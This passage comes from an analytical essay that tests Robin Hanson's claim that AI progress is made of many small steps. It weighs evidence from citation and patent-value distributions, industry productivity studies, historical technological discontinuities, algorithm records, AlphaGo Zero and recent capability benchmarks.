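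*Has ACL Lost Its Crown?* (Ma, Yao and colleagues, 2025) covers 60,406 AI papers presented at seven leading conferences between 2014 and 2024. The Gini coefficients for each conference and year mostly lay between 0.6 and 0.8, equivalent to log-variances from 1.4, which is close to the usual value, to 3.3, which is far above it. At most conferences, citation inequality fell to its lowest around 2019 to 2021 and then rose again. The coefficients are based on citations received in single calendar years, and over such short periods many papers have few or no citations, which raises the coefficients.

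Their totals for the whole decade allow another estimate. The table below uses four of the conferences: ICLR, which covers machine learning, and ACL, EMNLP and NAACL, which cover language processing. The last two columns come from fitting a lognormal curve to each conference's median citation count and its share of papers with more than 100 citations.

| Conference | Median citations | Papers above 100 citations | Average citations | Log-variance of fitted curve | Average implied by fitted curve |
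|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ICLR | 35 | 26.9% | 230 | 2.9 | 150 |
| ACL | 32 | 20.8% | 98 | 2.0 | 85 |
| EMNLP | 20 | 13.7% | 81 | 2.2 | 59 |
| NAACL | 26 | 15.8% | 163 | 1.8 | 64 |

All four log-variances are above 1.3. Part of the excess comes from mixing old papers with new ones, which have had less time to collect citations. If average citations fall tenfold from the oldest year to the newest, at a constant percentage rate, the mixing adds about 0.5. Subtracting this 0.5 leaves the three language conferences between 1.3 and 1.7, not far from the value for ordinary science, and ICLR at 2.4.

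The averages are harder to explain away, since the average NAACL paper has 163 citations, two and a half times what the fitted curve implies. The excess is about 250,000 of the conference's 415,000 citations, and most of it probably comes from the 19 or so papers with at least 1,000 citations each. If so, under 1% of the papers received around half of the citations. ICLR has a smaller excess of the same kind. Hanson's test could miss this excess if it were run only on the bulk of AI papers.

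*Artificial Intelligence Tools Expand Scientists' Impact but Contract Science's Focus* (2024) found a similar but milder pattern among papers that use AI as a tool in other sciences. The top 20% of these papers receive about 80% of the citations to the group, and in every field examined their citations are more concentrated than those of other papers. The gap is real but modest, since Traag reports that the most cited 25–30% or so of papers across science since the Second World War have received 80% of citations. That general figure corresponds to a log-variance of about 2, so 1.3 is too strict a standard for data that include uncited papers or mix fields and years.

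So Hanson's prediction looks roughly right for the typical AI paper and doubtful for the most cited ones. If the true log-variance for AI is 2.1 instead of 1.3, a hundred steps would spread the arrival date as widely as 12 equal steps instead of 27, and the standard deviation of a date 200 years off would rise from 38 years to 57. Early arrival would still be much less likely than with a single breakthrough. All of this assumes that a paper's citations are proportional to the size of its advance.

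### From citations to progress

Citation counts probably aren't proportional to merit. Scientists are more likely to cite papers that already have many citations, so a small early lead can grow into a large one even when two papers are equally good. The review that Hanson quotes describes models of this process in which each paper also has a "fitness", or appeal to other scientists, and its appeal fades with age. In *How Citation Boosts Promote Scientific Paradigm Shifts and Nobel Prizes*, Mazloumian, Eom and colleagues (2011) found that after Nobel laureates and other famous scientists published landmark papers, their earlier papers also began to collect citations faster because more people were paying attention to them.

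If this happened equally in every field, it would cancel out of a comparison between fields. A later paper with the same main title as the 2008 study, *Universality of citation distributions*, gives Hanson some support here. It separates a paper's fitness from how news of it spreads, and finds nearly identical distributions of fitness in physics, economics and mathematics. But those fields don't include AI, where crowding may be worse. Lu and colleagues found that 54% of researchers' moves between subfields of computer science were into AI. Many newcomers citing the same few famous papers would raise the Gini coefficient even if the advances were no larger than before. Lu and colleagues interpret the rise as a narrowing of attention.

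Hanson raised a different difficulty a few days after his original post. A paper's citations might depend on the rank of its advance within the field rather than on its size. The best paper of the year would then get about the same share of citations whether it was slightly better than the second best or a hundred times better. Every field would have the same curve however lumpy its progress, so the test couldn't show how lumpy that progress was. Hanson thought this unlikely and wanted clear evidence that fields differ greatly in lumpiness before he would believe it. But the shared curve he cites is what we would expect if only rank mattered, so it can't be used to dismiss the possibility. The wider curve for software engineering is better evidence for his view, because all fields would have equally wide curves if only rank mattered.

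Even if citations do grow with the size of an advance, the conclusion depends heavily on how fast they grow. If they grow only as the square root of size, an advance 100 times larger gets ten times the citations. The log-variance of the advances is then four times that of the citations, or 5.2, and the top 1% of advances account for about 48% of progress. If citations grow as the square of size, because fame exaggerates differences in merit, the log-variance of the advances is about 0.3 and the top 1% account for 4%. The same citation data fit both conversions, and nobody can check which is right because nobody can observe the quality of research directly, which Traag calls the fundamental problem of research evaluation.

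Citations may understate the largest advances, because scientists stop citing an idea's source once the idea becomes common knowledge. Traag's example is the Nash equilibrium, a game theory concept that people now use by name without citing the original paper. Papers also differ in how much of an advance they represent. One advance may be spread over a dozen papers, each with its own citations, while another paper may be cited often because it supplies a convenient dataset or piece of software.

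A lot of progress is never published. When readers of Hanson's post objected that companies keep their most important work secret, he answered that people who called recent progress lumpy were themselves pointing to published results. This was a fair reply in 2018, but it is weaker for later commercial systems, whose makers only partly describe their training methods. The unpublished work could shift the result either way, because companies have the strongest reason to hide big discoveries but also make thousands of small engineering improvements that nobody would bother to write up.

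Hanson later suggested that data on the value and citations of patents might be more directly relevant, and asked whether these were more unequally distributed in computer science, AI and machine learning than in other fields. Patent values are at least measured in money, so they don't depend on an unknown conversion from fame to usefulness.

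## Evidence from the value of patents and inventions

Economists have estimated the value of individual inventions for decades, and they agree that a small minority earn most of the money. This seems to contradict Hanson's first premise, that most of the value of innovation comes from many small steps. But some economists who studied how whole industries improve found that ordinary improvements contributed more than the original inventions.

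Even when most innovations are small, they may not supply most of the total value. Suppose two industries each make 100 innovations, 90 of which are small and worth $1 million each. In the first industry, nine others are worth $10 million each and one is worth $200 million, so the small ones supply 24% of the $380 million total. In the second, nine others are worth $3 million each and one is worth $20 million, so the small ones supply 66% of the $137 million total.

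### Pricing inventions one at a time

Scherer, Harhoff and Kukies (2000), in *Uncertainty and the size distribution of rewards from innovation*, compared eight sets of data on what inventions and young technology companies earned. The largest set of patents came from German applications filed in 1977 and included only those whose owners had paid renewal fees, a total of DM 16,075 per patent, until the patents expired in 1995. They used surveys and interviews to find out what each patent was worth. The other data covered royalties on university patents, venture capitalists' gains and losses on start-ups, the share prices of newly listed companies, and profits on new drugs.

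| Sample | Number | Share of value in top 10% | Tail exponent | Log-variance if lognormal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| German patents | 772 | 88% | 0.87 | 6.0 |
| German patents on US inventions | 222 | 81–85% | 0.43 | 4.7–5.4 |
| Harvard patent licences | 118 | 84% | 0.71 | 5.2 |
| Six universities' patent licences, by year | 350–466 | 92–93% | 0.61–0.65 | 7.0–7.6 |
| Start-ups (Venture Economics) | 383 | 62% | 0.97 | 2.5 |
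| Start-ups (Horsley Keogh) | 670 | 59% | 0.90 | 2.3 |
| Newly listed technology companies | 110 | 62% | 0.82 | 2.5 |
| New drugs, 1970s | 98 | 55% | 1.22 | 2.0 |
| New drugs, 1980–84 | 66 | 48% | 1.36 | 1.5 |

The last column gives the log-variance of a lognormal curve with the same top-10% share, for comparison with the figure of 1.3 for citations. Patent values are far more concentrated than citations. With a log-variance of 6, the top 1% of patents would hold about 55% of the value, while the top 1% of papers receive about 12% of citations. The German figure would be higher if the sample included patents that owners had let lapse, since most of those were presumably worth little.

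Drugs look much more like scientific papers. Scherer and colleagues suggest this may be because several patents often protect one drug. If so, each drug is a bundle of larger and smaller inventions, and bundles vary less in value than the inventions inside them. They also warn that the drug estimates assumed the same profit margin on every product. If best-selling drugs had higher margins, profits were more concentrated than the table shows.

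An older method uses renewal fees instead of surveys to estimate what patents are worth. Many countries charge a regular fee to keep a patent in force, so an owner who pays must think the patent is worth at least that much. *apportioning value in patent portfolio license and sale agreements*, an article for licensing professionals, reports the economist Ariel Pakes's 1986 results. The top 10% of patents held 69% of the value in France, 56% in the United Kingdom and 47% in Germany. The bottom half held 2%, 3% and 7%, respectively.

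The two figures, 88% and 47%, are very different even though both describe German patents. Renewal fees are a poor guide to the value of the best patents, because paying them shows only that a patent is worth more than the fee. One patent in the survey was worth about a billion marks, and its owner paid the same fees as everyone else who kept a patent to full term. Estimates of the top patents' value from renewal data therefore depend heavily on the curve that the economist assumes. The survey's weakness is that its total depends heavily on what a few owners said about their best inventions.

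Hanson's premise does not hold for patents under either figure, at least if a patent's value means what it earns its owner. Even in Pakes's German data, the less valuable half of patents accounts for almost none of the total value.

### Whether the variance is finite

Every tail exponent in the table is below 2, where a power law's variance is infinite. All but the two for drugs are also below 1, where even the average is infinite. Taken at face value, the exponents below 1 would mean that the total value of a collection of patents is unpredictable, however many it contains.

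However, the samples don't follow a power law across their whole range. A power law is a straight line on a chart with logarithmic scales. Wherever Scherer and colleagues had values for individual inventions, the line bent downwards, so very large values were rarer than a power law fitted to the smaller ones would predict. The exponents in the table come from roughly the top quarter of each sample, where the line was often close to straight. *Exploring the Tail of Patented Invention Value Distributions* (Harhoff, Scherer and Vopel, 1997), an earlier study of the German patents, tried three kinds of curve on the most valuable ones and found that a lognormal fitted best. A lognormal distribution always has a finite variance, although it can be very large.

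According to Sanditov's *Patent Citations, the Value of Innovations and Technological Trajectories* (2005), Gerald Silverberg and Bart Verspagen reached the opposite conclusion. They used extreme-value theory, the statistics of rare, very large values, to argue that a power law fits the tail better than a lognormal, provided researchers choose correctly where the tail begins.

A few hundred patents are probably too few to distinguish a lognormal from a power law. A lognormal with a log-variance of 6 bends only slowly on the logarithmic chart. Its slope would give an apparent tail exponent of about 0.7 at the top 10% of patents and 1.1 at the top 1%, so the estimate of 0.87 for the German patents is about what a lognormal would produce. The exponent would not reach 2 until roughly the top one in 800,000 patents, far beyond the range of a sample of 772.

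In practice, both curves mean that a few inventions dominate any collection of ordinary size. Scherer and Harhoff (2000), in *Technology Policy for a World of Skew-Distributed Outcomes*, conclude that governments and investors cannot get rid of most of the risk by backing many projects. This counts against Hanson's argument that jumps average out over a wide field. If inventions are as unequal in value as citations, it takes 67 of them for the standard deviation of their total value to fall to 20% of its average, and if they are as unequal as the German patents, it takes about 10,000. In the second case, the jumps do average out, but only in a field that produces thousands of inventions.

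### Adding up improvements within an industry

A direct way to measure how much small improvements matter is to track a factory's costs for decades. Hollander's *The Sources of Increased Efficiency* did this with thirty years of records from Du Pont's rayon plants. Few companies release such detailed cost records, so most of the evidence is less direct.

Oil refining provides the best-known example. In 1942 the industry gained fluid catalytic cracking, a new process for breaking large oil molecules into smaller ones. According to *Evaluation of Improvements in Petroleum Refining Technology*, it was at first no more profitable than existing processes. Its great potential emerged over the next fifty years through many improvements, none as brilliant as the original idea. *Managing process innovation through incremental improvements* (1994) found that later changes to refining processes gave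 higher returns, discounted to present value, than the new processes themselves.

These results support Hanson, but they measure only the sum of all the improvements to a process, not how unequal the improvements were. The essay *One Process* uses published data to rank the productivity gains at a glass container factory by size. The sizes fall off smoothly, with the second largest roughly half the largest, the third roughly a third, and so on. There is no gap between breakthroughs and minor tweaks.

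Under that rule, small improvements matter but don't dominate. If there were 30 improvements, the largest would supply 25% of the total gain, the top three 46%, and the smallest 15 only 17%. The essay's fit is by eye and based on a single factory, so these figures illustrate what a continuous range of sizes implies and are not a measurement for industry in general.

The broadest study, *How Destructive is Innovation?* (Garcia-Macia, Hsieh and Klenow, 2016), covers nearly the whole US economy. The researchers had no direct record of innovations, so they inferred them from employment at private nonfarm businesses between 1983 and 2013. When a company takes over a rival's product, it gains many jobs and the rival loses many. When it improves a product it already sells, its workforce usually changes much less. The researchers built a model that included both processes and the creation of entirely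 new products, then adjusted it to match data such as how many jobs companies created and destroyed and how often they closed. They used the model to estimate how much each source contributed to productivity growth.

| Source of growth | 1983–1993 | 1993–2003 | 2003–2013 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole economy: companies improving their own products | 59% | 64% | 73% |
| Whole economy: companies displacing rivals' products | 28% | 28% | 23% |
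| Whole economy: brand-new products | 13% | 9% | 5% |
| Information technology: companies improving their own products | 77% | 61% | 78% |
| Information technology: companies displacing rivals' products | 17% | 36% | 15% |
| Information technology: brand-new products | 6% | 3% | 4% |

The first row concerns only who makes an improvement, so it can't be read as the share of growth from small innovations. A chipmaker may double the speed of its own processor, and a newcomer may capture a market with a product that is only slightly better. The model assumes that both kinds of improvement have the same average size, about 7.5% in the first decade. It also assumes the general shape of the distribution of sizes, so it isn't evidence about how concentrated progress is.

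The shares also depend on the data. When Garcia-Macia and colleagues replaced employment with estimates based on manufacturers' productivity, the share of growth from companies improving their own products in the last decade fell from 73% to 41%. When they measured changes in employment over one year instead of five, the share was 83%. Klenow and Li (2020) used the opening, closing and growth of plants in *Innovative Growth Accounting*, and also found that most growth comes from companies improving their own products. But they attributed almost half of all growth to companies no more than five years old, while Garcia-Macia and colleagues had attributed between 21% and 33% to new companies. If anything, this makes it harder to equate improvements to a company's own products with routine tinkering by old companies.

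### Why profits and progress come apart

An invention's profits depend on much more than how far it advances a technology. If two companies make nearly equal technical advances but customers all choose the slightly better product, one company earns a fortune and the other earns nothing. An important invention can also earn its owner little if competitors copy it or there is no market for it yet.

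Scherer and colleagues' data on newly listed companies show how unequal returns can become after an invention works. Companies seldom go public before showing that at least one product is technically feasible. Scherer and colleagues imagined investing $1,000 in each of 110 companies that went public between 1983 and 1986. By the end of 1995 the investments were worth $534,580, and three companies, Adobe, Concord Computing and Amgen, made up 39% of that.

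The gap between companies widened over time. Among the survivors, with Microsoft added, the slope used to measure inequality, which is lower when inequality is greater, fell from 0.96 at the end of 1987 to 0.47 at the end of 1995. Monthly changes in share prices were almost random. If a company's value rises or falls by a random percentage each month, the changes compound, and after enough months the values of many such companies form a lognormal distribution even if they all started equal. Microsoft was probably an exception to this randomness, because IBM's early choice of its operating system for personal computers locked in later customers.

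Luck seems to be only part of the explanation, because the most detailed simulations by Scherer and colleagues fitted best when the opportunities themselves also differed greatly in value. The researchers also tested whether differences in the chance of success could be enough, using earlier research on projects at 16 large companies. On average, a project had a 57% chance of technical success, then a 65% chance of reaching the market, then a 74% chance of earning an adequate return. In a simulation where every project had the same potential profit and only these chances varied, the top 10% of projects earned just 24% of the profits, too little to explain the concentration in the table.

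Patents also leave out a great deal of innovation. Garcia-Macia and colleagues note that many innovative companies never patent, especially outside manufacturing. *Patenting with the stars* (2023) adds that patent counts miss open-source software, which anyone may use and modify, and which is important in AI research. If most of the missing work consists of small tweaks, counting it could greatly reduce the share of value that comes from the top patents. Suppose an industry's patents are worth $100 million, and the most valuable tenth account for $88 million of that. If engineers also make unpatented tweaks worth $300 million, those top patents account for only 22% of the value of all innovation. But some of the missing innovations are large, so counting the missing work could instead increase the share of value that comes from the top innovations.

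The hardest problem is how to divide the credit when inventions need each other. Sanditov quotes the economic historian Nathan Rosenberg, who observed that the benefits of one invention often came only after several others had been made. Even the bicycle boom of the 1890s depended on air-filled tyres, ball bearings and the precision grinding machines that made the bearings. The fifty years of improvements to fluid catalytic cracking would have been worth nothing without the original idea, but that idea was worth no more than existing processes until it was improved. One could therefore credit the original idea with all the later gains or with none of them.

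*One Process* quantifies this with a model in which technologies form a tree, with one basic technology at the root, three that depend on it, nine that depend on those, and 27 at the outer edge, for a total of 40. An improvement at the root benefits all 40 technologies, while an improvement at the edge benefits only the technology improved. If each technology improves once, there are 142 benefits in total. The root improvement supplies 40 of them, or 28%, and the 27 improvements at the edge together supply 19%.

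The essay concedes that these benefits don't spread automatically, because somebody has to adapt each dependent technology, and much of that work is innovation too. If half the credit for each of the 102 indirect benefits goes to whoever did the adapting, the root improvement's share falls to 14%, and the adaptations and edge improvements together supply 55%. The machines and their performance are the same, but small innovations now account for most of the value, which they didn't before the credit was split.

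For the arrival date of human-level AI, the timing of the gains matters more than who deserves credit for them. Fluid catalytic cracking supports Hanson because the benefits of a major idea arrived visibly over decades. But it also supports his opponents, because nobody could begin those improvements until someone had the idea. A forecaster in 1935 who knew that most gains in refining came from small changes would still not have known when this series of changes would start.

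### Patents in computing and AI

The closest match to the comparison between fields that Hanson asked for is a 1998 study by the economist Mark Schankerman, also described in *Apportioning value in patent portfolio license and sale agreements*. Schankerman estimated the value of patent protection separately for four fields, including electronics, and found highly unequal values in all four. This suggests that electronics is not unusual in having a few very valuable patents. It is weak evidence about AI, since the patents are decades old and electronics covers everything from radios to computer chips.

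Garcia-Macia and colleagues' figures for information technology are more recent, and are some evidence that computing progresses differently when it progresses fastest. Productivity in the sector grew by about 12% a year from 1983 to 1993, 26% a year in the next decade and 10% a year in the decade after. The share of growth from companies displacing their rivals roughly doubled to 36% during the fast decade, then fell back. Garcia-Macia and colleagues warn that their model assumes steady growth within each decade, which fits this sector badly, and that employment may understate productivity gains in such a fast-growing industry.

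They also had to change the model to fit the sector. The original version could match such rapid growth only if a few improvements were so large that the variance of product quality became infinite. They avoided this by setting a minimum size for every improvement, so that many fairly large steps could produce the same growth. Since both versions could match the sector's growth, we can't tell from the growth rate alone whether computing advanced through a few enormous improvements or many substantial ones.

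## Evidence from performance records of technologies and AI systems

Performance records avoid the problem of dividing credit among inventions, because they show only how good the best machine was at each date. To look for large steps, researchers plot the record over time and convert each jump into years of progress at the earlier rate. AI Impacts' *Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015), which its researchers updated until 2020, gives an example. Suppose a record stood at 600 units five years ago and had been rising by two units a year, and a new machine now reaches 800. The extra 200 units would have taken 100 years at the old rate but took only five, so the new machine arrived 95 years earlier than the trend predicted.

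### Jumps of a century or more

The researchers applied this method to 38 trends, from the height of buildings to the ratings of chess programs. They found 88 jumps of at least ten years' progress, including 39 of at least 100 years. Many of the jumps were in records too patchy to establish the earlier trend, and the researchers judged only 20 of the 88 to be clear breaks from trend. Grace (2020), in *Discontinuous progress in history*, describes the ten events that clearly put at least one record more than a century ahead of its trend.

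| Event | Record | Years ahead | What lay behind it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pyramid of Djoser, about 2650 BC | Tallest structure | Over 1,000 | Egypt's first colossal stone building |
| First transatlantic telegraph, 1858 | Speed of a short message across the Atlantic | 2,085 | Telegraphs already worked on land |
| *Great Eastern*, 1850s | Size of ship | About 400 | One engineer's ambition |
| Second transatlantic telegraph, 1866 | Speed of a short message across the Atlantic | 1,335 | New money after the first cable failed |
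| Paris Gun, 1918 | Altitude | 227 | A wish to frighten Parisians from 75 miles away |
| First non-stop transatlantic flight, 1919 | Speed of carrying a weapon across the Atlantic | 351 | Aircraft gained enough range |
| George Washington Bridge, 1931 | Longest bridge span | Over 100 | A new theory of bridge design and a busy crossing |
| Nuclear weapons, 1945 | Energy per weight of explosive | About 7,000 | The discovery of fission and a huge budget |
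| Intercontinental missile, 1957 | Speed of carrying a weapon across the Atlantic | About 500 | Rockets gained enough range |
| A new ceramic superconductor, 1987 | Warmest superconductor | 140 | A surprising class of materials found the year before |

On average, these large, clear jumps supplied 14% of the progress in a trend. In the 12 trends that had at least one, they supplied 38%. This favours Hanson, especially because the researchers picked trends that looked likely to contain jumps, so the share for technology in general is probably lower. The average trend had about one such jump per thousand years, or a 1% chance per decade. *A prior for technological discontinuities*, a separate count, judged that 12 of 50 technologies had seen a big discontinuity. If a stricter check confirmed a third of those, as its author supposed, the share would be 8%, compared with 32% of AI Impacts' trends.

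Few of the ten events came from a sudden insight. The *Great Eastern* weighed about five times as much as any earlier ship, but its owners never filled its holds, and some 40 years passed before anyone built a larger one. The Paris Gun fired shells 25 miles up when the previous known record was about one mile, and Grace suspects that such a gun had been feasible for some time but not worth building. Similarly, a company that spent many times more than anyone else on a single AI training run could bring human-level AI forward by years without any new idea.

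Aircraft and missiles made the Atlantic speed record jump for a different reason. The Wright brothers' first plane could fly at about 30 miles per hour, roughly the average speed of the record ocean liner in 1909. Planes became much faster in the 16 years after that first plane, but this didn't affect the record until one could fly the 1,600 miles or so across. Then all the improvements in speed counted at once. A missile without power for most of its flight has to travel at about 7,000 knots to get across, so the first to succeed was bound to break the record by a wide margin. Anyone following the range of rockets could have predicted this, though not from the record alone.

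Changes in the pace of progress may affect the arrival date more than jumps do. Grace found that 15 of the 38 trends had sped up or slowed down sharply, and in 14 of those 15 a sharp change coincided with a jump. After the superconductor discovery of 1987, for example, the record temperature rose by 5.7 degrees a year, up from 0.4. If 60 years of work remain at the current pace, a jump equal to ten years of progress saves ten years, while doubling the pace saves 30.

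The locomotive record that Hanson cites could contain a change in the rate of progress. In his AI Impacts interview, he described the curve from memory and mentioned only the size of its jumps. But progress can speed up sharply without a large jump. Land speed records contain no jump equal to ten years of progress, measured against a straight line through all the records, yet their yearly gain rose from 1.8 to 164 miles per hour around the time jet-powered cars appeared.

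### Algorithms on paper and in use

Computing offers a closer comparison with AI, and the evidence there is split. *How Fast Do Algorithms Improve?* (Sherry and Thompson, 2021) traces the history of 113 families of algorithms using 57 textbooks and more than 1,137 research papers. A family is all the methods that solve one problem exactly, such as sorting a list. The paper counts a new algorithm as an improvement only if it makes the number of operations grow more slowly with the size of the problem. A simple way to sort n items takes about n² operations, and a better one takes about n × log n, which makes it roughly 100 times faster for a thousand items and roughly 50,000 times faster for a million.

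Just under half of the algorithm families had hardly improved, while 14% had improved by more than 1,000% a year on average because someone had found a way to avoid an exponential number of operations. The average family had seen only 1.44 improvements since its first algorithm. Sherry and Thompson write that computer chips improved smoothly, while algorithms saw "large, but infrequent improvements".

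If AI research works like this, Hanson's second premise is wrong. But their definition leaves out most small improvements. Making a sorting program twice as fast, for example, doesn't count because it doesn't change how the running time grows with input size. They also studied only exact solutions, while AI systems mostly produce approximate ones.

*Algorithmic Progress in Six Domains* (Grace, 2013) looked instead at the performance of working programs and found mostly incremental progress, fairly smooth from year to year. Chess programs gained about 50 Elo points a year for four decades (a player with a 200-point lead should win about three games in four). Go programs gained about one stone, a unit of handicap, a year for three decades. The largest number anyone had split into prime factors grew by about 5.5 digits a year for two decades. In several of these areas, faster hardware supplied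 around half of the progress, which would have smoothed the curves even if the ideas came in bursts.

Progress was much less even in some of Grace's records. In contests for programs that solve logic puzzles, some problems took almost as long as they had two years earlier, while others took a tiny fraction of the time. In optimisation software, some new versions brought more than five times as much progress as others. Computer vision had what looked like a breakthrough in October 2012, when a neural network later known as AlexNet got about 15% of images wrong in a contest where everyone else got about 25% wrong. In an email Grace quotes, Yann LeCun, who had pioneered this type of network, wrote that the entire field "was stunned". He attributed the success to a very efficient program for graphics chips, a large dataset and eight months of trying out tricks on a well-established method.

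By AI Impacts' measure, AlexNet was less than ten years ahead of trend, but that trend is uncertain because it rests on only two years of earlier contest results. Chess is a better test because its record is longer. AI Impacts' *Historic trends in chess AI* found that the largest jump between 1984 and 2018, in 2008, was four years ahead of trend.

Paul Christiano has guessed that about 10% of progress on algorithmic problems people care about comes from big jumps, measured on a logarithmic scale. AI Impacts' figure for its historical trends, on the same kind of scale, is 16%. Christiano based his guess on general familiarity with the field, which he said was not that deep. He expected the share to be lower for problems that matter more to people, reasoning that when many people want a result, they find the easy gains early and leave little for anyone to find all at once.

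One critic replied that this rule depends on where one draws the boundary of a field. When the Wright brothers succeeded, few people were working on heavier-than-air flight, but many were working on flight if balloons and airships count. After any surprise, a defender of the rule can say that hardly anyone was working on the winning technology. A forecaster has to choose the boundary beforehand, and for AI it isn't obvious whether the field is "AI", "language models" or some method that three people are trying out now.

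### Whether jumps average out

Hanson considers all mental tasks together, and argued in *Why Not Wait On AI Risk?* that this category is wide enough for jumps in performance to average out.

Suppose AI improves at 100 tasks, and the standard deviation of the yearly gain on each task equals its average. If the gains are independent, the standard deviation of the overall gain, averaged across tasks, is only 10% of its average, and progress looks smooth. If the gains are correlated because the same methods help with many tasks, the variance of the overall gain is ρ + (1 − ρ)/n times the variance for one task, where n is the number of tasks and ρ is the correlation between any two of them. With a correlation of 0.1, the standard deviation is 33% of the average, and with 0.5 it is 71%. Even with 10,000 tasks, the figures are 32% and 71%.

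If one general method serves every task, the correlation is close to 1, and the overall record is about as jumpy as the record for a single task.

The historical evidence for averaging is mixed. Grace and her colleagues found 4.6 jumps per trend in narrow features of products, such as the size of ships, and 0.7 per trend in everything else. Nuclear weapons were thousands of years ahead of the trend in energy per weight, but they weren't clearly a cheaper way to produce explosions. But trends in basic physics were not especially jumpy, even though one might expect them to have few parts to average over.

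Grace also points out that progress in a wider category can be less smooth than in a narrow one, because a world record tracks the best technology rather than the average. Rockets and balloons might each climb a little higher every year, but the altitude record bends sharply when rockets overtake balloons. Christiano thinks that in important fields people usually anticipate such changes, because a new technology generally starts out worse than the old one and attracts substantial investment well before it catches up. Observers can then watch two smooth curves approach each other.

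Human-level AI as defined here requires the ability to do nearly all mental tasks, so its arrival date depends on the tasks where progress is slowest, not on average or best performance. A jump that doesn't improve AI performance on those tasks doesn't bring the date any closer, which supports Hanson's view. But a general method that improves performance on the slowest tasks along with the others could bring it much closer.

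### The dispute over AlphaGo Zero

The best-known argument about a general method concerns AlphaGo Zero, which Google DeepMind announced in October 2017. Earlier versions of AlphaGo first learned from thousands of human games, but AlphaGo Zero started from random moves and learned only by playing against itself (Silver and Hassabis, 2017).

AlphaGo Zero used a single neural network that took the board position and produced a probability for each possible move and an estimate of who would win. Before each move in training, a search procedure used the network to explore 1,600 simulated continuations, and it usually found better moves than the network would have chosen unaided. After each batch of games, the training program adjusted the network to match the search's choices and to predict the winners. The improved network then made the next search stronger. Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues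 report in *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge* that, after three days and 4.9 million games, AlphaGo Zero won 100 games to 0 against the version of AlphaGo that had defeated the champion Lee Sedol. It played on four specialised chips, while its opponent used 48.

Yudkowsky (2017), in *AlphaGo Zero and the Foom Debate*, argued that AlphaGo Zero looked "nothing like the Hansonian hypothesis". As he understood it, Hanson expected AI to need a great deal of knowledge about each domain and specialised parts from many companies. AlphaGo Zero discarded centuries of human knowledge of Go and got better. A single laboratory built it with a simple design, partly from ideas that others had already published. In about two years, Go programs went from never coming close to beating a professional to being far better than any human. Yudkowsky granted that Go is a closed system in which a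 program can learn everything by playing itself, but noted that humans had still needed centuries to learn it.

The ratings that Silver and colleagues published make the jump look less like a single step.

| Version | Date | Elo rating | Learned from human games |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaGo Fan | October 2015 | 3,144 | Yes |
| AlphaGo Lee | March 2016 | 3,739 | Yes |
| AlphaGo Master | January 2017 | 4,858 | Yes |
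| AlphaGo Zero, after 40 days' training | October 2017 | 5,185 | No |

AlphaGo Master used the same learning algorithm and network design as AlphaGo Zero but also drew on human games and hand-built features. It had already made 77% of the gain from AlphaGo Lee to the final AlphaGo Zero, so most of the improvement did not come from giving up human knowledge. Silver and colleagues tested two changes to the network separately. A newer type of network added over 600 points, and merging two networks into one added about 600 more. The 100–0 result came from several substantial improvements in 19 months.

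Still, the ratings support part of Yudkowsky's case. Human knowledge turned out to be unnecessary, and progress was far faster than before. According to AI Impacts' *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in Go* (2020), programs had needed more than 30 years to get from human beginner level to superhuman play.

Hanson replied that computer science already had a number of simple, general tools that beat humans at particular jobs, such as sorting lists or fitting a line to data, and that AlphaGo Zero was another. He argued that most real problems need complicated combinations of such tools, so finding one more is weak evidence that a few will be enough. One reader objected that AlphaGo Zero had replaced a complicated combination, since earlier Go programs contained many parts designed specifically for Go.

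Whether Hanson's comparison with earthquakes holds depends on how large the advance is. Suppose someone thinks there is a 90% chance that the sizes of AI advances are lognormal with a log-variance of 1.3, like citations, and a 10% chance that they follow a power law with a tail exponent of 1.5. An advance at least ten times the average size has about a 0.5% chance under the lognormal and 0.6% under the power law. Seeing one raises the probability of the power law from 10% to only 12%, so the comparison holds. An advance at least 50 times the average size has about a one in 32,000 chance under the lognormal and one in 1,800 under the power law. Seeing one raises the probability of the power law from 10% to about 66%.

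Geologists can ignore a single earthquake because they have records of many, including very large ones. Hanson's reply fails when the old estimate rests on few cases, when it implied that the new event was almost impossible, or when the event shows that the process has changed. A method that works on many problems might be the start of a different pattern of progress, and older records would then be a poor basis for predicting it.

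The size of AlphaGo Zero's gain by this standard is unclear. It was an enormous jump within Go but a tiny one as a share of all the mental work people do, and Hanson's estimate concerns AI as a whole. The method's later results in other games are therefore more informative. By December 2017, DeepMind had used nearly the same method to beat the best programs at chess, with about a day of training, and at shogi, a Japanese relative of chess. Hanson had said that two large gains in a row would be stronger evidence, although gains from one method are hardly independent. One of Yudkowsky's readers made a very rough calculation that the new chess program had about 5,000 times as much processing power as its opponent, and that the opponent might have played as well with equal power.

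In 2020 another reader, Daniel Kokotajlo, wrote that much of Yudkowsky's argument also applied to GPT-3, an early large language model from OpenAI. It too had a simple design, and it beat many specialised programs without training on their particular tasks. A year later he judged that GPT-3 had been a year or two ahead of everyone else. That lead came from a very general method, but it is far short of the decade that AI Impacts required for even a moderate jump.

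### AI capabilities up to late 2026

Since then, researchers have built measures that track general ability, not just skill at one game. The Epoch Capabilities Index, from the research group Epoch AI, combines many benchmarks into one scale. In September 2026, Epoch AI reported that the best score had risen by about 14 points a year over the previous two years. *The Epoch Brief* of 11 November 2026 reported that Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 had scored 174, beating the record of 169 held by OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra.

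Epoch AI noted that the new score was above the earlier trend. But five points is only about four months of progress at 14 points a year, and some of that time had already passed since the previous record. Within about a week, Epoch AI found that OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra had roughly tied that score. On this measure, the newest models seem to have small leads and close competitors, as Hanson would expect.

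The pace of progress has changed more noticeably than the size of the steps. In December 2025 Epoch AI estimated that progress on the index had sped up around April 2024, from about 8 points a year to about 15. METR, an organisation that tests AI systems, found signs of a similar change with a different method. For *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025), it timed skilled people on a range of tasks, mostly in software, and then worked out the length of task, in human time, that each AI system could complete with a 50% success rate. This length, which METR calls the system's time horizon, had doubled about every seven months since 2019, and possibly faster from 2024.

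A change in the doubling time can move a forecast by years even without a jump. METR put the time horizon of the best system in early 2025 at about 50 minutes. That horizon would have to double between seven and eight times to reach tasks that take a person a working month, or 167 hours. This would take about four and a half years with a doubling time of seven months, and about two and a half years with a doubling time of four months.

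### What a smooth curve can hide

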